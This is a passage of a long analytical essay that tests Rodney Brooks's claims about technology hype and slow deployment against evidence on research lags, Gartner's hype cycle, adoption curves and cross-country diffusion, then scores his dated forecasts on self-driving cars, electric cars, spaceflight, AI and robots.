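For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues drew up their list of discoveries before looking at the outcomes. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading science journals for papers whose authors clearly stated that a discovery might treat or prevent disease. They found 101 such discoveries and checked what had become of each about twenty years later. Twenty-seven had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had led to one with favourable results. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those extensively.

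Brooks's research scale ends with a solid demonstration, and a favourable randomised trial is a fair medical equivalent. Fewer than one in five of these discoveries reached that stage in about twenty years, although their discoverers had published in top journals and called them promising. Most of the others were unlikely to reach it later, because a discovery that had not led to a published human study within ten to twelve years rarely led to one afterwards. Neural networks look like an exception, since Brooks says people declared them dead many times before they worked. Discoveries reached human studies about eight times as fast when the original paper had an author from industry, though companies presumably joined the projects that were already closest to working.

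In 2008 the same group worked backwards from 32 treatments, each claimed to work in at least one study from 1990 to 2004 that had been cited at least a thousand times. For each treatment, they counted the years from the first paper or patent on making or isolating the substance to the earliest of these highly cited studies. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. The surgeon David Gorski quotes their paper at length in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

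Much of that delay comes from treatments that later proved disappointing. Their median was 44 years, compared with 17 for treatments whose results held up. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they greatly improved survival, and better studies then contradicted the claims. Seventeen years is therefore the better figure for real advances, and it falls within Brooks's ten to twenty. Individual cases in that group ranged from 4 to 50 years, so the median is a poor guide to how long any one advance will take.

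Requiring a thousand citations is also an odd way to choose which treatments to study. The blog post *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) criticises it for favouring treatments for common or high-profile diseases. The requirement excluded bone marrow transplants, all antibody treatments for cancer and all proteins made by genetic engineering. These omissions could have raised or lowered the median. Human insulin from engineered bacteria went from the laboratory to the market in about four years, between 1978 and 1982. Researchers invented the method for making monoclonal antibodies in 1975, but American regulators did not approve one for treating cancer until 1997.

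Medicine also has a slow testing stage that most technologies lack; software companies, for example, can usually test on their customers. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* reports on 22 new cancer treatments that entered German clinical guidelines between 2022 and 2024. They took about nine years on average from the start of the first human trial to a recommendation. Where the recommendation rested on a large final-stage trial, only 1.7 of those years came after the results appeared, so testing took up most of the time.

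For computing, the best-known evidence is a chart called "tire tracks" for its appearance, which committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have updated several times since 1995. The 2012 version, in the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology*, has one line for university research and another for industrial research in each field. A dashed line marks the period after the first significant products, and a green line shows when the resulting industry's annual revenue exceeds a billion dollars.

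The 1995 committee concluded that at least ten years, and more often fifteen, pass between initial research on a major new idea and commercial success. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) also gives ten to fifteen years, but the same chapter states that every case on the chart took decades to get from first concept to successful market. Work on speech recognition, for instance, began in earnest in the early 1970s, but the first successful product for recognising continuous speech on personal computers did not appear until 1997. In the 2012 edition, the chapter *Key Lessons About the Nature of Research in Information Technology* replaces "every case" with "often".

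The two statements may both be true if "first concept" means the earliest version of an idea and "initial research" means the work that led fairly directly to a product. The same ambiguity about the starting point is why estimates for neural networks range from five years to seventy-nine. The ten to fifteen years also look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. The figure was unchanged in the Council's slides for a 2015 presentation, after twenty years of new examples. The committees selected those examples, all successes, to argue for steady federal funding, which is also the lesson Brooks draws from robot mapping. In the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a later committee wrote that the time varies widely and that it is hard to predict which research will yield benefits quickly.

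In 1991 the economist Edwin Mansfield found a shorter lag by surveying 76 large American firms about products and processes they could not have developed without recent academic research. The average gap between the research and the first commercial use was about seven years. However, he defined "recent" as within fifteen years, so he could not have found a lag of twenty years.

Ten to twenty years is a reasonable typical figure for research that succeeds, but Brooks may apply it to too early a stage, the solid demonstration. Mansfield and the National Academies both measure the time to a product or an industry, which normally comes later. If their figures are right, a demonstration often comes less than ten years after the research that directly produced it. Brooks's range better fits the whole period from discovery to first successful use, and none of these studies supports it as a minimum.

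### Testing the hype cycle

Brooks puts no number on hype, but Gartner, a company that sells technology research and advice to businesses, does. It has published its hype cycle charts since 1995. They plot expectations of a technology against time, and Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

1. At the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or an early demonstration attracts attention.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, publicity runs ahead of results, and there are more failures than successes.
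3. In the trough of disillusionment, the excitement wears off and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. On the slope of enlightenment, other organisations learn how to adapt the technology to their own work.
5. On the plateau of productivity, it becomes mainstream.

Gartner estimates that an innovation often takes between three and five years to go through the hype cycle, though some drop out. That would be hard to reconcile with Brooks's estimate of twenty years or more for deployment.

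Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs on the curve, so testing the curve requires another measure of expectations. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placings with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended basing the placings on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but not necessarily with this model.

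The venture capitalist Michael Mullany took a simpler approach in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), following technologies from one of Gartner's annual charts to the next. According to TechRecipe's summary of his counts, more than 200 technologies appeared on the charts, over 50 of them for only one year. Just a few, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, progressed as Gartner predicted. In 2024 The Economist extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others become widely used without a slump. Of the technologies that do slump, about six in ten never recover.

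If The Economist used the same list for both estimates, about half of all the technologies entered a trough, since four-tenths of a half is a fifth. The cycle is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to a technology in its first boom. It is even more misleading about one that has just crashed, because the curve on the chart always recovers, while the estimates suggest that most technologies in a trough stay there. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, observes that their promoters regularly use the chart to present each failure as a passing dip.

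These counts still rely on Gartner's judgment of where each technology belongs on its chart. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based". A technology can also leave the chart for reasons other than failure. Podcasts appeared on it only once, yet hundreds of millions of people now listen to them. Mullany's count therefore supports Brooks's claim that attention moves on quickly, often within a year or two, but it is weaker evidence of how many technologies fail.

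### What became of Brooks's examples

Brooks thinks hyped technologies very rarely change everything. The counts fit this view fairly well, though his own examples are less clear-cut than he suggests.

| Example | What promoters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Programs would capture specialists' knowledge, so firms could lay the specialists off | The boom collapsed in the late 1980s, but firms still run rule-based programs for tax, credit and fraud checks |
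| IBM Watson | After winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it would advise doctors on treating cancer | IBM agreed in 2022 to sell much of its health data business, then reused the name for an AI platform, watsonx, in 2023 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Tiny machines would build objects atom by atom | Nobody has built a general-purpose one, though nanoparticles have many uses, including in Covid vaccines |
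| Blockchain | Shared ledgers would replace many of the records that banks and other firms keep | Many corporate projects closed, while cryptocurrencies grew |
| Metaverse | People would work, shop and meet in virtual worlds | Meta's division for it lost over $60 billion between 2020 and 2024, though virtual worlds remain popular for games |
| Hyperloop | Passenger capsules would travel through near-vacuum tubes at the speed of an airliner | No commercial line exists, and the best-funded company, Hyperloop One, closed in 2023 |

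Hyperloop is the clearest failure, though Brooks may exaggerate when he writes that all its companies have shut down. Hardt Hyperloop in the Netherlands and the Swiss firm Swisspod were still running test tracks in 2025. In most of the other cases, the grand promise failed but some of the technology survived under a different name or in a narrower market. An engineer who learned to write expert systems in 1985 could have kept using that skill for decades, though hardly any employer would have advertised for it under that name.

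Bitcoin mining is still a large industry, so Brooks is wrong to write that computers are no longer heating up the world by mining bitcoin and that data centres for training LLMs do so instead. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly half a percent of the world's consumption. Blockchains are also used for stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers tie them to an ordinary currency. Stablecoins in circulation exceeded $300 billion that October, a few months after the United States passed a law to regulate them.

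Brooks's case is much stronger for blockchain as a general business technology. The shipping company Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, their container-tracking system, in early 2023. The Australian Securities Exchange abandoned a blockchain replacement for its settlement system in 2022 after years of work and wrote off about A$250 million. Ordinary databases did most of these jobs well enough. Blockchain has therefore disappeared from many of the areas where consultants recommended it, but it remains in finance, where Brooks's 2017 view that it would slowly win people's confidence may still prove right.

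The metaverse may also be too young for a verdict. The National Academies' 2020 committee wrote that virtual and augmented reality were starting to come into wide use after five decades of research, thanks to lighter, cable-free headsets. That was too optimistic, at least about the speed. But the committee also listed technologies that revived after researchers or funders had neglected them, including neural networks. In 1995, someone could easily have had good evidence for putting neural networks on a list of fads that were "pretty much gone".

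### Investment as a measure of expectations

Investment is a measure of expectations that doesn't require analysts to place technologies on a curve. In June 2024, Gartner judged that generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) had passed its peak of expectations. According to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, Gartner acknowledged in the same document that investment in AI had reached a new high.

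Investors' expectations kept rising for two more years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, based on figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). The four companies and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). That total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

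The Nasdaq Composite, an index in which technology companies carry the most weight, then fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, The Next Web, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

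This was a setback for expectations, but a share price reflects expected profits, and a technology can be very useful without producing much profit, since competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed the fall on 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Only the worry about returns has much to do with whether AI works, and a good product may still be too expensive to supply.

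In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept growing. Anyone who took share prices as a measure of usefulness would have been too optimistic about the internet in 1999 and far too pessimistic in 2002. Similarly, $3 trillion of commitments shows only that a handful of companies think AI will be useful enough to justify them, or fear what will happen if their competitors are right.

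Brooks treats hype mainly as a source of bad forecasts, but it also attracts investment. Investors in the 1990s lost fortunes on fibre-optic cable that later carried other companies' traffic cheaply. A boom can therefore speed up deployment by funding capacity early, and a crash can slow it down by cutting off the money. This makes the hype and deployment scales less independent than his essay implies.

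### How steep an adoption curve has to be

When a technology spreads through one population, the share of people or firms that have adopted it often follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here S(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t, t₀ is the year when the share reaches half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve follows from the assumption that the share grows at the rate kS(1 − S). Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. The slow start matches Brooks's point about cautious customers.

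The curve turns his durations into values of k. At 10% adoption, e^(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9, so t is (ln 9)/k years before the midpoint. By symmetry, the curve reaches 90% the same number of years after it. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes

2 × (ln 9)/k ≈ 4.4/k years.

If that takes 20 years, k is about 0.22, and if it takes 50 years, k is about 0.09. But Brooks's deployment scale starts with a product on sale, so it may make more sense to count from 1% of eventual adopters to half of them, which takes almost the same time, 4.6/k years.

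| Case | k | Years from 10% to 90% | Years from 1% to 50% | Yearly growth while still rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa, 1930s | About 1.0 | 4 | 5 | 170% |
| Brooks's minimum for software | 0.22 | 20 | 21 | 25% |
| Electricity in American homes, 1899 to 1930 | About 0.13 | 34 | 35 | 14% |
| A fifty-year spread | 0.09 | 49 | 51 | 9% |

The corn figure comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states. Adoption in Iowa rose from 10% to 90% in about four years, although each farmer decided separately and many had reason to be cautious. This speed counts against any general rule that physical products need more than twenty years, but it fits Brooks's reasons for delay, because the seed raised yields on farmers' existing land with their existing machinery, and they could try it in one field first.

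Hybrid corn also shows why adoption can be rapid after a long delay, which the steepness of the adoption curve does not measure. Farmers in Alabama started planting it roughly a decade after those in Iowa, largely because seed companies had to breed varieties for each region and began with the most profitable regions.

The last column gives an early test of Brooks's minimum for software. If a product is still rare and its users are increasing by much more than 25% a year, its adoption curve is steeper than he allows. The test can be wrong, though, because it is hard to tell from early figures where the curve will level off. A product may double its users every year and then run out of people who want it. The logistic curve also measures only whether people have adopted a technology, so a farmer who has planted a new crop in one trial field counts the same as one who plants nothing else.

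### Arrival and depth of use across countries

The broadest evidence on the speed of diffusion comes from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate how long each technology took to reach each country. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average in an October 2008 draft was 47 years. The lags varied a great deal between technologies and countries, and newer technologies arrived faster than older ones.

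The method relies on a technology's adoption curve having roughly the same shape in different countries. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates this with landline telephone calls, measured against the size of the economy, in six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. A curve shifted to the right means that the technology arrived later, and a curve shifted down means that the country uses it less. Records often begin long after a technology arrives, so Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the shape of the curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Their lags are therefore estimated from a model, not calculated from observed dates of first use.

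The 45-year average adoption lag doesn't measure Brooks's deployment scale, because an adoption lag usually starts before there is a solid product and ends long before mass adoption. The average also gives a small, poor country the same weight as the United States, where many of these technologies were in use within a few years. The figure is more relevant to his economic scale. If an average country waited 45 years before it started using a technology, that technology could hardly have reshaped most of the world's national economies in under 50 years. It could still have reshaped most of the world's output sooner, because a few rich countries that adopt early produce so much of it.

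Comin and Martí Mestieri added the downward shifts to the analysis in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, which used data on 25 technologies and 139 countries to separate the adoption lag from the intensity of use. They found that the lag averaged 42 years and that countries outside the West, once they had a technology, used it only 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Over time, poor countries came to receive new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. Comin and Mestieri concluded that differences in diffusion could account for most of the growing productivity gap between countries, and that intensity of use mattered more than the lag.

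This supports Brooks's argument better than any of his own examples, though he doesn't mention it. A technology can arrive quickly but have little economic effect if people use it lightly or in only a few firms. The evidence also shows that his scheme has no separate category for how intensively people use a technology. A country could reach mass adoption without going on to use the technology more intensively.

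### Whether the lags have shrunk

The time before a technology arrives seems to have fallen considerably. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, the average lag is over a century for steam and motor ships, but under a decade for the internet. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the analysis to 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and renewable energy, and also finds that lags have declined. Its overall average is 41 years, close to that of the earlier studies, but an average over two hundred years of technologies would hide a recent change.

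Part of the decline may come from the age of the technologies, which distorts these samples as it does Brooks's list. A technology from 1990 that spread slowly will be missing from many countries' records, or from the study altogether. The choice of invention date also affects the measured lag. The internet is fourteen years older if it is dated from its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969 than from the protocols that replaced the ARPANET's in 1983. That difference is very large for a lag of under ten years, but small compared with the decline from a lag of more than a century.

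*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, supports this with a separate measurement of how quickly countries become more alike in their use of a given technology. It found that the differences shrink by 4% a year on average, which would halve them in about seventeen years. Countries converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Convergence can be faster even as the gap in depth widens, because countries that start late catch up quickly at first and then level off below the leaders, and for newer technologies they have levelled off further below.

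Brooks was therefore too dismissive of the reader who asked whether the cycles were getting shorter. New technologies reach most countries much sooner than they did in the nineteenth century, and a forecaster who applied the steamship's lag to the mobile phone would have been wrong by generations. But this does not show that firms now reorganise their work around a technology any faster once they have it, which is the delay Brooks cares most about. The adoption lags that Comin and Hobijn found to be shrinking cover the period before a product is in common use, and the evidence on depth gives little reason to expect that the later stages have sped up as much.

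## How Brooks's own dated forecasts have turned out

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published three tables of dated forecasts, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He complained that pundits made wild predictions without taking responsibility for them, so he promised to score his own every New Year's Day until 2050. By his own scoring, most of the forecasts that have come due were right. But most of these were only forecasts that something would not happen soon, which are easy to get right when progress is slow. He did worse when he named a year by which something would happen.

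Brooks dates his forecasts with three labels. NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before 2028, BY 2028 means it will happen by the end of that year, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050. Some events have both a NET and a BY date, which form a window. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) set out the colours for the yearly reviews: green for an accurate forecast, red for one that was too pessimistic and blue for one that was too optimistic.

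Brooks set his dates using a rule of thumb based on how far each technology had progressed. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he thought it was a very long way off, even if the physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If versions were already in use at scale and the remaining work was mostly evolutionary, he thought it might arrive fairly soon, provided people wanted it. By this rule, electric cars and reusable rockets were "easy", while flying cars and the Hyperloop were hard.

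### The score by type of forecast

In July 2026 Brooks closed seven forecasts early, some by eighteen months, because he thought their outcomes were already certain. If each date counts as a separate forecast, his tables contain 53, of which 34 are now closed and 19 are open, including five marked NIML. The table below follows his scores and comments, and treats one forecast that gave only a year as a BY.

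| Type | Closed | Held | Failed or disputed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than (NET) | 24 | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| By (BY) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Not in my lifetime (NIML) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A NET ("no earlier than") forecast counts as accurate no matter how long after its date the event happens. Brooks predicted that cargo for later crews would not land on Mars before 2026, and none has. He now doubts that people will land there before 2040. He calls his remaining Mars forecasts, NET 2032 and NET 2036, wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark both as "not wrong".

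A NET forecast also comes true if nobody attempts what it describes. Brooks expected special motorway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for these forecasts, since nobody was working on either idea. He changed the colour of the lane forecast to mark it as too optimistic.

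The BY forecasts are a harder test because a delay can make them wrong. Six of the nine were right. One of those six had a deadline of 2017, which had already passed when Brooks published it, and three were about what would excite the press or the AI field. The other two were among the five forecasts about machines that somebody had to build and operate. A private company flew people to the edge of space in 2018, and a US rocket carried people into orbit in 2020, a year before his deadline.

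Brooks missed the other three. He expected a second US company to launch people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing did not do so until June 2024. He expected suborbital tourist flights to be weekly by 2026. They are not, and Blue Origin, which had been planning for that pace, paused its programme in January 2026 to concentrate on the Moon. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use in 2025, which did not happen. All three forecasts were too early, even though Brooks is one of the field's best-known sceptics. Five cases are very few, but they support his claim that deployment is slower than people expect.

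Brooks may have scored his forecast about the conversational agent too harshly. By 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and an outside judge might have accepted that as long-term memory. Brooks wanted something closer to human memory of events, probably with continuous updating of the model. He lost a point by holding the technology to a high standard, which is some evidence against critics' accusation that he chooses his standards to suit his score.

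### The next big thing in AI

Brooks forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He said that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it, but he did not say what it would be. When a reader asked him in 2019 which papers he meant, he replied that he couldn't say, because AI researchers publish tens of thousands a year. At the start of 2023 he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

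A year later, Brooks credited himself with a correct forecast for LLMs, in a review quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also counted the forecast as a success and described him as fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time".

LLMs, however, are a form of deep learning. In a Hacker News discussion of the scorecard (sashank_1509 and benreesman, 2025), sashank_1509 called the forecast "clearly false" for that reason. Brooks had anticipated this objection in his January 2022 review. He saw that the transformer and the other candidates he considered all derived from deep learning, and wrote that if this was all he got he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". He also thought that LLMs were much less important than people imagined, but two years after that review he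 gave himself a good grade for them.

Brooks's best defence is a comment he wrote under the original post in January 2018. A reader called Yann had objected that deep learning would not go away. Brooks agreed, but said he expected its hype bubble to burst and a new "poster child" for AI to emerge, which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. LLMs fit that description very well. He deserves credit for forecasting a change in the hype, but not a change in research, because LLMs still use deep learning.

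Even the forecast about hype was not very risky. Brooks's list of earlier big things in AI includes neural networks three times and at least half a dozen others, so a new one was quite likely to appear in any five-year window. He admits he was lucky with the date, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before his window opened.

Brooks's forecast about the press was less accurate than his score suggests. He had written that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. At the beginning of 2020 he could find only opinion pieces by people who weren't reporters. A year later he scored the forecast as met because The Economist and some other outlets had accepted that deep learning was oversold, which is a much weaker claim than that its era was over. The stories he expected would also have been wrong, because deep learning was about to produce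 ChatGPT.

### Electric cars and the Falcon 9

Brooks forecast that battery-electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Some readers took offence at his pessimism, and for a while sales growth seemed to support them. The share rose from 1.7% in 2020 to an average of 5.9% over the four quarters of 2022, or about 86% a year. At that rate it would have reached about 38% in 2025, proving the forecast wrong.

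Growth then slowed abruptly. The quarterly figures that Brooks collected average 7.6% for 2023 and 8.2% for 2024. The share for 2025 was below 8.5%, even though buyers rushing to use a federal tax credit before it expired pushed the third quarter to a record 10.5%. Brooks closed the forecast as correct in July 2026 and called his date wildly optimistic.

He was right, but the reasons are partly political. Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, reached 89% in 2024 with much the same technology, and Brooks writes that a country chooses how far to electrify its cars. His rule of thumb did not account for tax credits or tariffs. The case also shows how badly two years of rapid growth can mislead a forecaster, and Brooks has warned against this kind of extrapolation since 2017.

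His other "easy" technology went the opposite way. He made several forecasts about spaceflight, some of them in response to promises by SpaceX, but none about how often its existing rocket, the Falcon 9, would fly. The growth that surprised him most therefore doesn't count against his score at all. His figure of 38% a year comes from the two launch totals, 46 and 582, which are eight years apart. The calculation is

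(582 / 46)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 0.37

or 37% a year, so his arithmetic is nearly right. But both numbers are cumulative totals since the first launch in 2010, and a cumulative total rises even when activity is constant. SpaceX launched 18 Falcon 9s in 2017. If it had launched exactly 18 a year for the next eight years, the total would have reached 190, and the same formula would show growth of 19% a year in a business that had not grown.

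Launches per year are a better measure. They rose from 18 in 2017 to about 160 in 2025, when SpaceX was launching more than three a week, and

(160 / 18)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 0.31

which is 31% a year. That is still extraordinary for a large machine, and faster than the early growth of about 25% a year that matches Brooks's minimum for software. One company's launches are not an adoption curve, however. The first decade was also slow. SpaceX needed ten years to reach one launch every two weeks, and only five more to multiply that rate by six.

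Brooks's rule put both technologies in the same category, but one grew almost ninefold in eight years and the other stalled at under a third of the share he had thought possible by 2027. The rule seems useful for judging whether engineers can build something, but much less so for judging how fast people will adopt it.

### What counts as driverless

Brooks forecast that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to add forty in 2027 to prove him wrong. He closed the forecast eighteen months early, which was reasonable. When he closed it, he relaxed his definition of "driverless" to allow remote assistance, but still excluded services with a safety driver in a front seat.

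Brooks had already changed his definition of "driverless" more than once. He did not define it in the 2018 tables. In January 2019 he wrote that a truly driverless service has no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". By January 2022 he was also ruling out anyone "in the loop at a company office". The later test is stricter because it also excludes services in which an employee advises a car without operating it, for example by telling it to go around a parked truck.

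The stricter test keeps one important forecast from counting as wrong. Brooks had said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo now had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of simply marking the forecast as too pessimistic. The category covers achievements that resemble what he forecast but differ from what companies had promised.

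In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the rule only for the 50-city forecast, which is correct under either definition. If he had also relaxed it for the 2032 forecast, he would have had to count that one as wrong, because he had predicted the service would take at least fourteen years and it arrived in under seven.

Brooks replies that he was forecasting what everyone was promising at the time, cars that drove themselves. Waymo's cars still depend on several groups of human helpers. He argues that this matters commercially because the appeal of a driverless taxi was not having to pay a driver, and remote staff reduce that saving. Some of his defenders on Hacker News made a similar point. One said that a few decades ago "self-driving" would have meant a car that people could buy from a dealer and that would drive itself anywhere, and that nobody would have used the word for taxis in a few American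 cities.

When calvinfo posted the next review on the same site, as *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" over this, citing reports to California that Waymo drove about ten thousand miles per disengagement in 2024. Another commenter replied that the figure counts only switches to full manual control and leaves out remote advice, whose frequency companies keep secret. bhelkey accepted the correction and agreed that a car needing help every ten or twenty minutes would not really be driving itself.

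A year earlier, in the 2025 discussion, the same critic, bhelkey, had made a harsher accusation, calling Brooks's evaluation dishonest for saying that even a restricted driverless taxi service was unlikely before 2050. bhelkey had misread Brooks's comment, which was about a different forecast, for cars that people drive at some times and that work as driverless taxis at others.

bhelkey was on firmer ground about home robots. Brooks had forecast no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter. He scored this as correct after excluding small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing except scramble about. The original forecast mentions neither condition, and a laboratory demonstration doesn't need children in the room.

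Brooks has a stronger defence of his taxi forecast than the one he usually gives. Just before the table on cars in his 2018 post, he wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses". He published this condition with the forecasts, which he did not do with the rule about remote staff. If Waymo still loses money, the 2032 forecast has not yet failed on its original terms. But most people who read only the table would say he was too pessimistic about the cars, and he would look more candid if he said so too.

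Brooks avoided this kind of argument over flying cars by defining them in advance. The owner must be able to drive one anywhere a car can go, in ordinary office clothes and after no more than a few hours' training. In 2026 a Hacker News commenter claimed that a company had already met the NET 2036 forecast by starting production. Others answered that its vehicle would be limited to about 25 miles per hour on public roads. That limit clearly disqualifies it under Brooks's definition.

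### What a self-scored record can test

Brooks was closer to the truth than the people he was arguing with. He kept a list of twenty forecasts that industry executives had made about self-driving cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. Given those forecasts, Brooks's own "no earlier than 2028" was a substantial claim. He has left the original post online and reported many of his misses.

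A date such as NET ("no earlier than") 2028 does not show how confident Brooks was. He may have thought an earlier date slightly unlikely or almost impossible, and the two deserve different amounts of credit. Commenters on the 2026 review asked for percentages, and one suggested prediction markets, where other people settle the outcome. With percentages, a reader could check whether the events he called 90% likely happened about nine times in ten.

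An outside scorekeeper would also catch errors. Brooks says he has never changed the wording or dates in his tables, but he originally predicted the first restricted driverless taxi service for no earlier than 2022, and by 2022 the date in his table was no earlier than 2021. This looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect the score because he judged that no such service existed even at the end of 2021.

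A more basic limit is that his forecasts are less than nine years old, so they cannot confirm that software takes twenty years to deploy or that an economy takes fifty to change. They can only show that many things took longer than eight years, and most of those were technologies that barely existed in 2018.

### Forecasts for 2026 to 2035

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (spring 2025), Brooks added five forecasts that run until 1 January 2036. In each, he predicted whether something would happen in that period, but not in which year. He did not say what would prove the forecasts wrong, so the tests in the right-hand column are suggestions.

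| Subject | Brooks's forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Successful machines will imitate physical systems directly, for problems in materials and physics | General-purpose digital quantum machines do most of the commercially useful work |
| Self-driving cars | Waymo and Zoox (owned by Amazon) will decide whether the technology succeeds in the US, and the rate of human intervention will decide whether it is profitable | Another company builds a large, profitable US service, or costs other than human help decide who makes money |
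| Humanoid robots | Hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" beside human ones, and walking robots will be unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanism | Robot hands do varied manual work at close to human speed, or robots of today's mechanical design walk safely among people at work |
| Neural computation | Researchers will find several promising successors to the artificial neuron of 1960, but no clear winner | One successor becomes standard in leading AI systems, or no serious candidates appear |
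| LLMs | Tracing outputs to the data behind them, and machinery that restricts what LLMs do, will be the key to good products | LLMs do important work reliably and at scale with little of either |

Brooks could defend his forecast that robot hands will remain "pathetic" against almost any evidence, because he says they may improve markedly and still deserve the word. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 forecast that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040. If both are right, robot hands must go from pathetic to dexterous and generally available in about four years, which would be very fast by his own standards.

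The LLM forecast is similarly loose. Brooks cites the links in Google Gemini's answers as an early example of explainability. But "which data led to what outputs" more naturally refers to training data, and a link to a relevant web page does not show which training data led the model to its answer.

Brooks made a factual error about quantum computers. He wrote that by late 2024 they had factored 35-bit numbers, which can be as large as 34 billion. A commenter on the 2026 review pointed out that the paper he cited refers to the number 35, which needs only six bits. Progress by that measure has therefore been far slower than Brooks thought, which supports his case against digital quantum computers. The same commenter warned, though, that the size of the numbers factored will be a poor measure until error correction works.

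A commenter in the same discussion also disputed the forecast about cars, guessing that the vehicle's price and maintenance affect profit more than human intervention does. Company accounts could eventually show whether that is right.

The forecast about neural computation is the most direct test of the research scale. Brooks thinks the cost of training and running today's networks gives researchers an enormous incentive to replace the 1960 neuron, but he expects no clear winner within ten years. If one new design takes over before 2036, money and effort will have sped up the process more than he says they can.

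## Driverless cars and humanoid robots in use

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in fifteen American cities, and Waymo, the company that runs most of them, has been doubling its fleet about once a year. Sales of humanoid robots are growing even faster, but the buyers are mainly laboratories, schools and entertainment companies. Few of the robots do the manual work their makers promise. Brooks is right that both technologies are still tiny compared with the markets they might transform. He is less reliable on the details. Remote assistance, the cost he stresses most for driverless cars, looks smaller than he suggests.

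### From a research van to a taxi service

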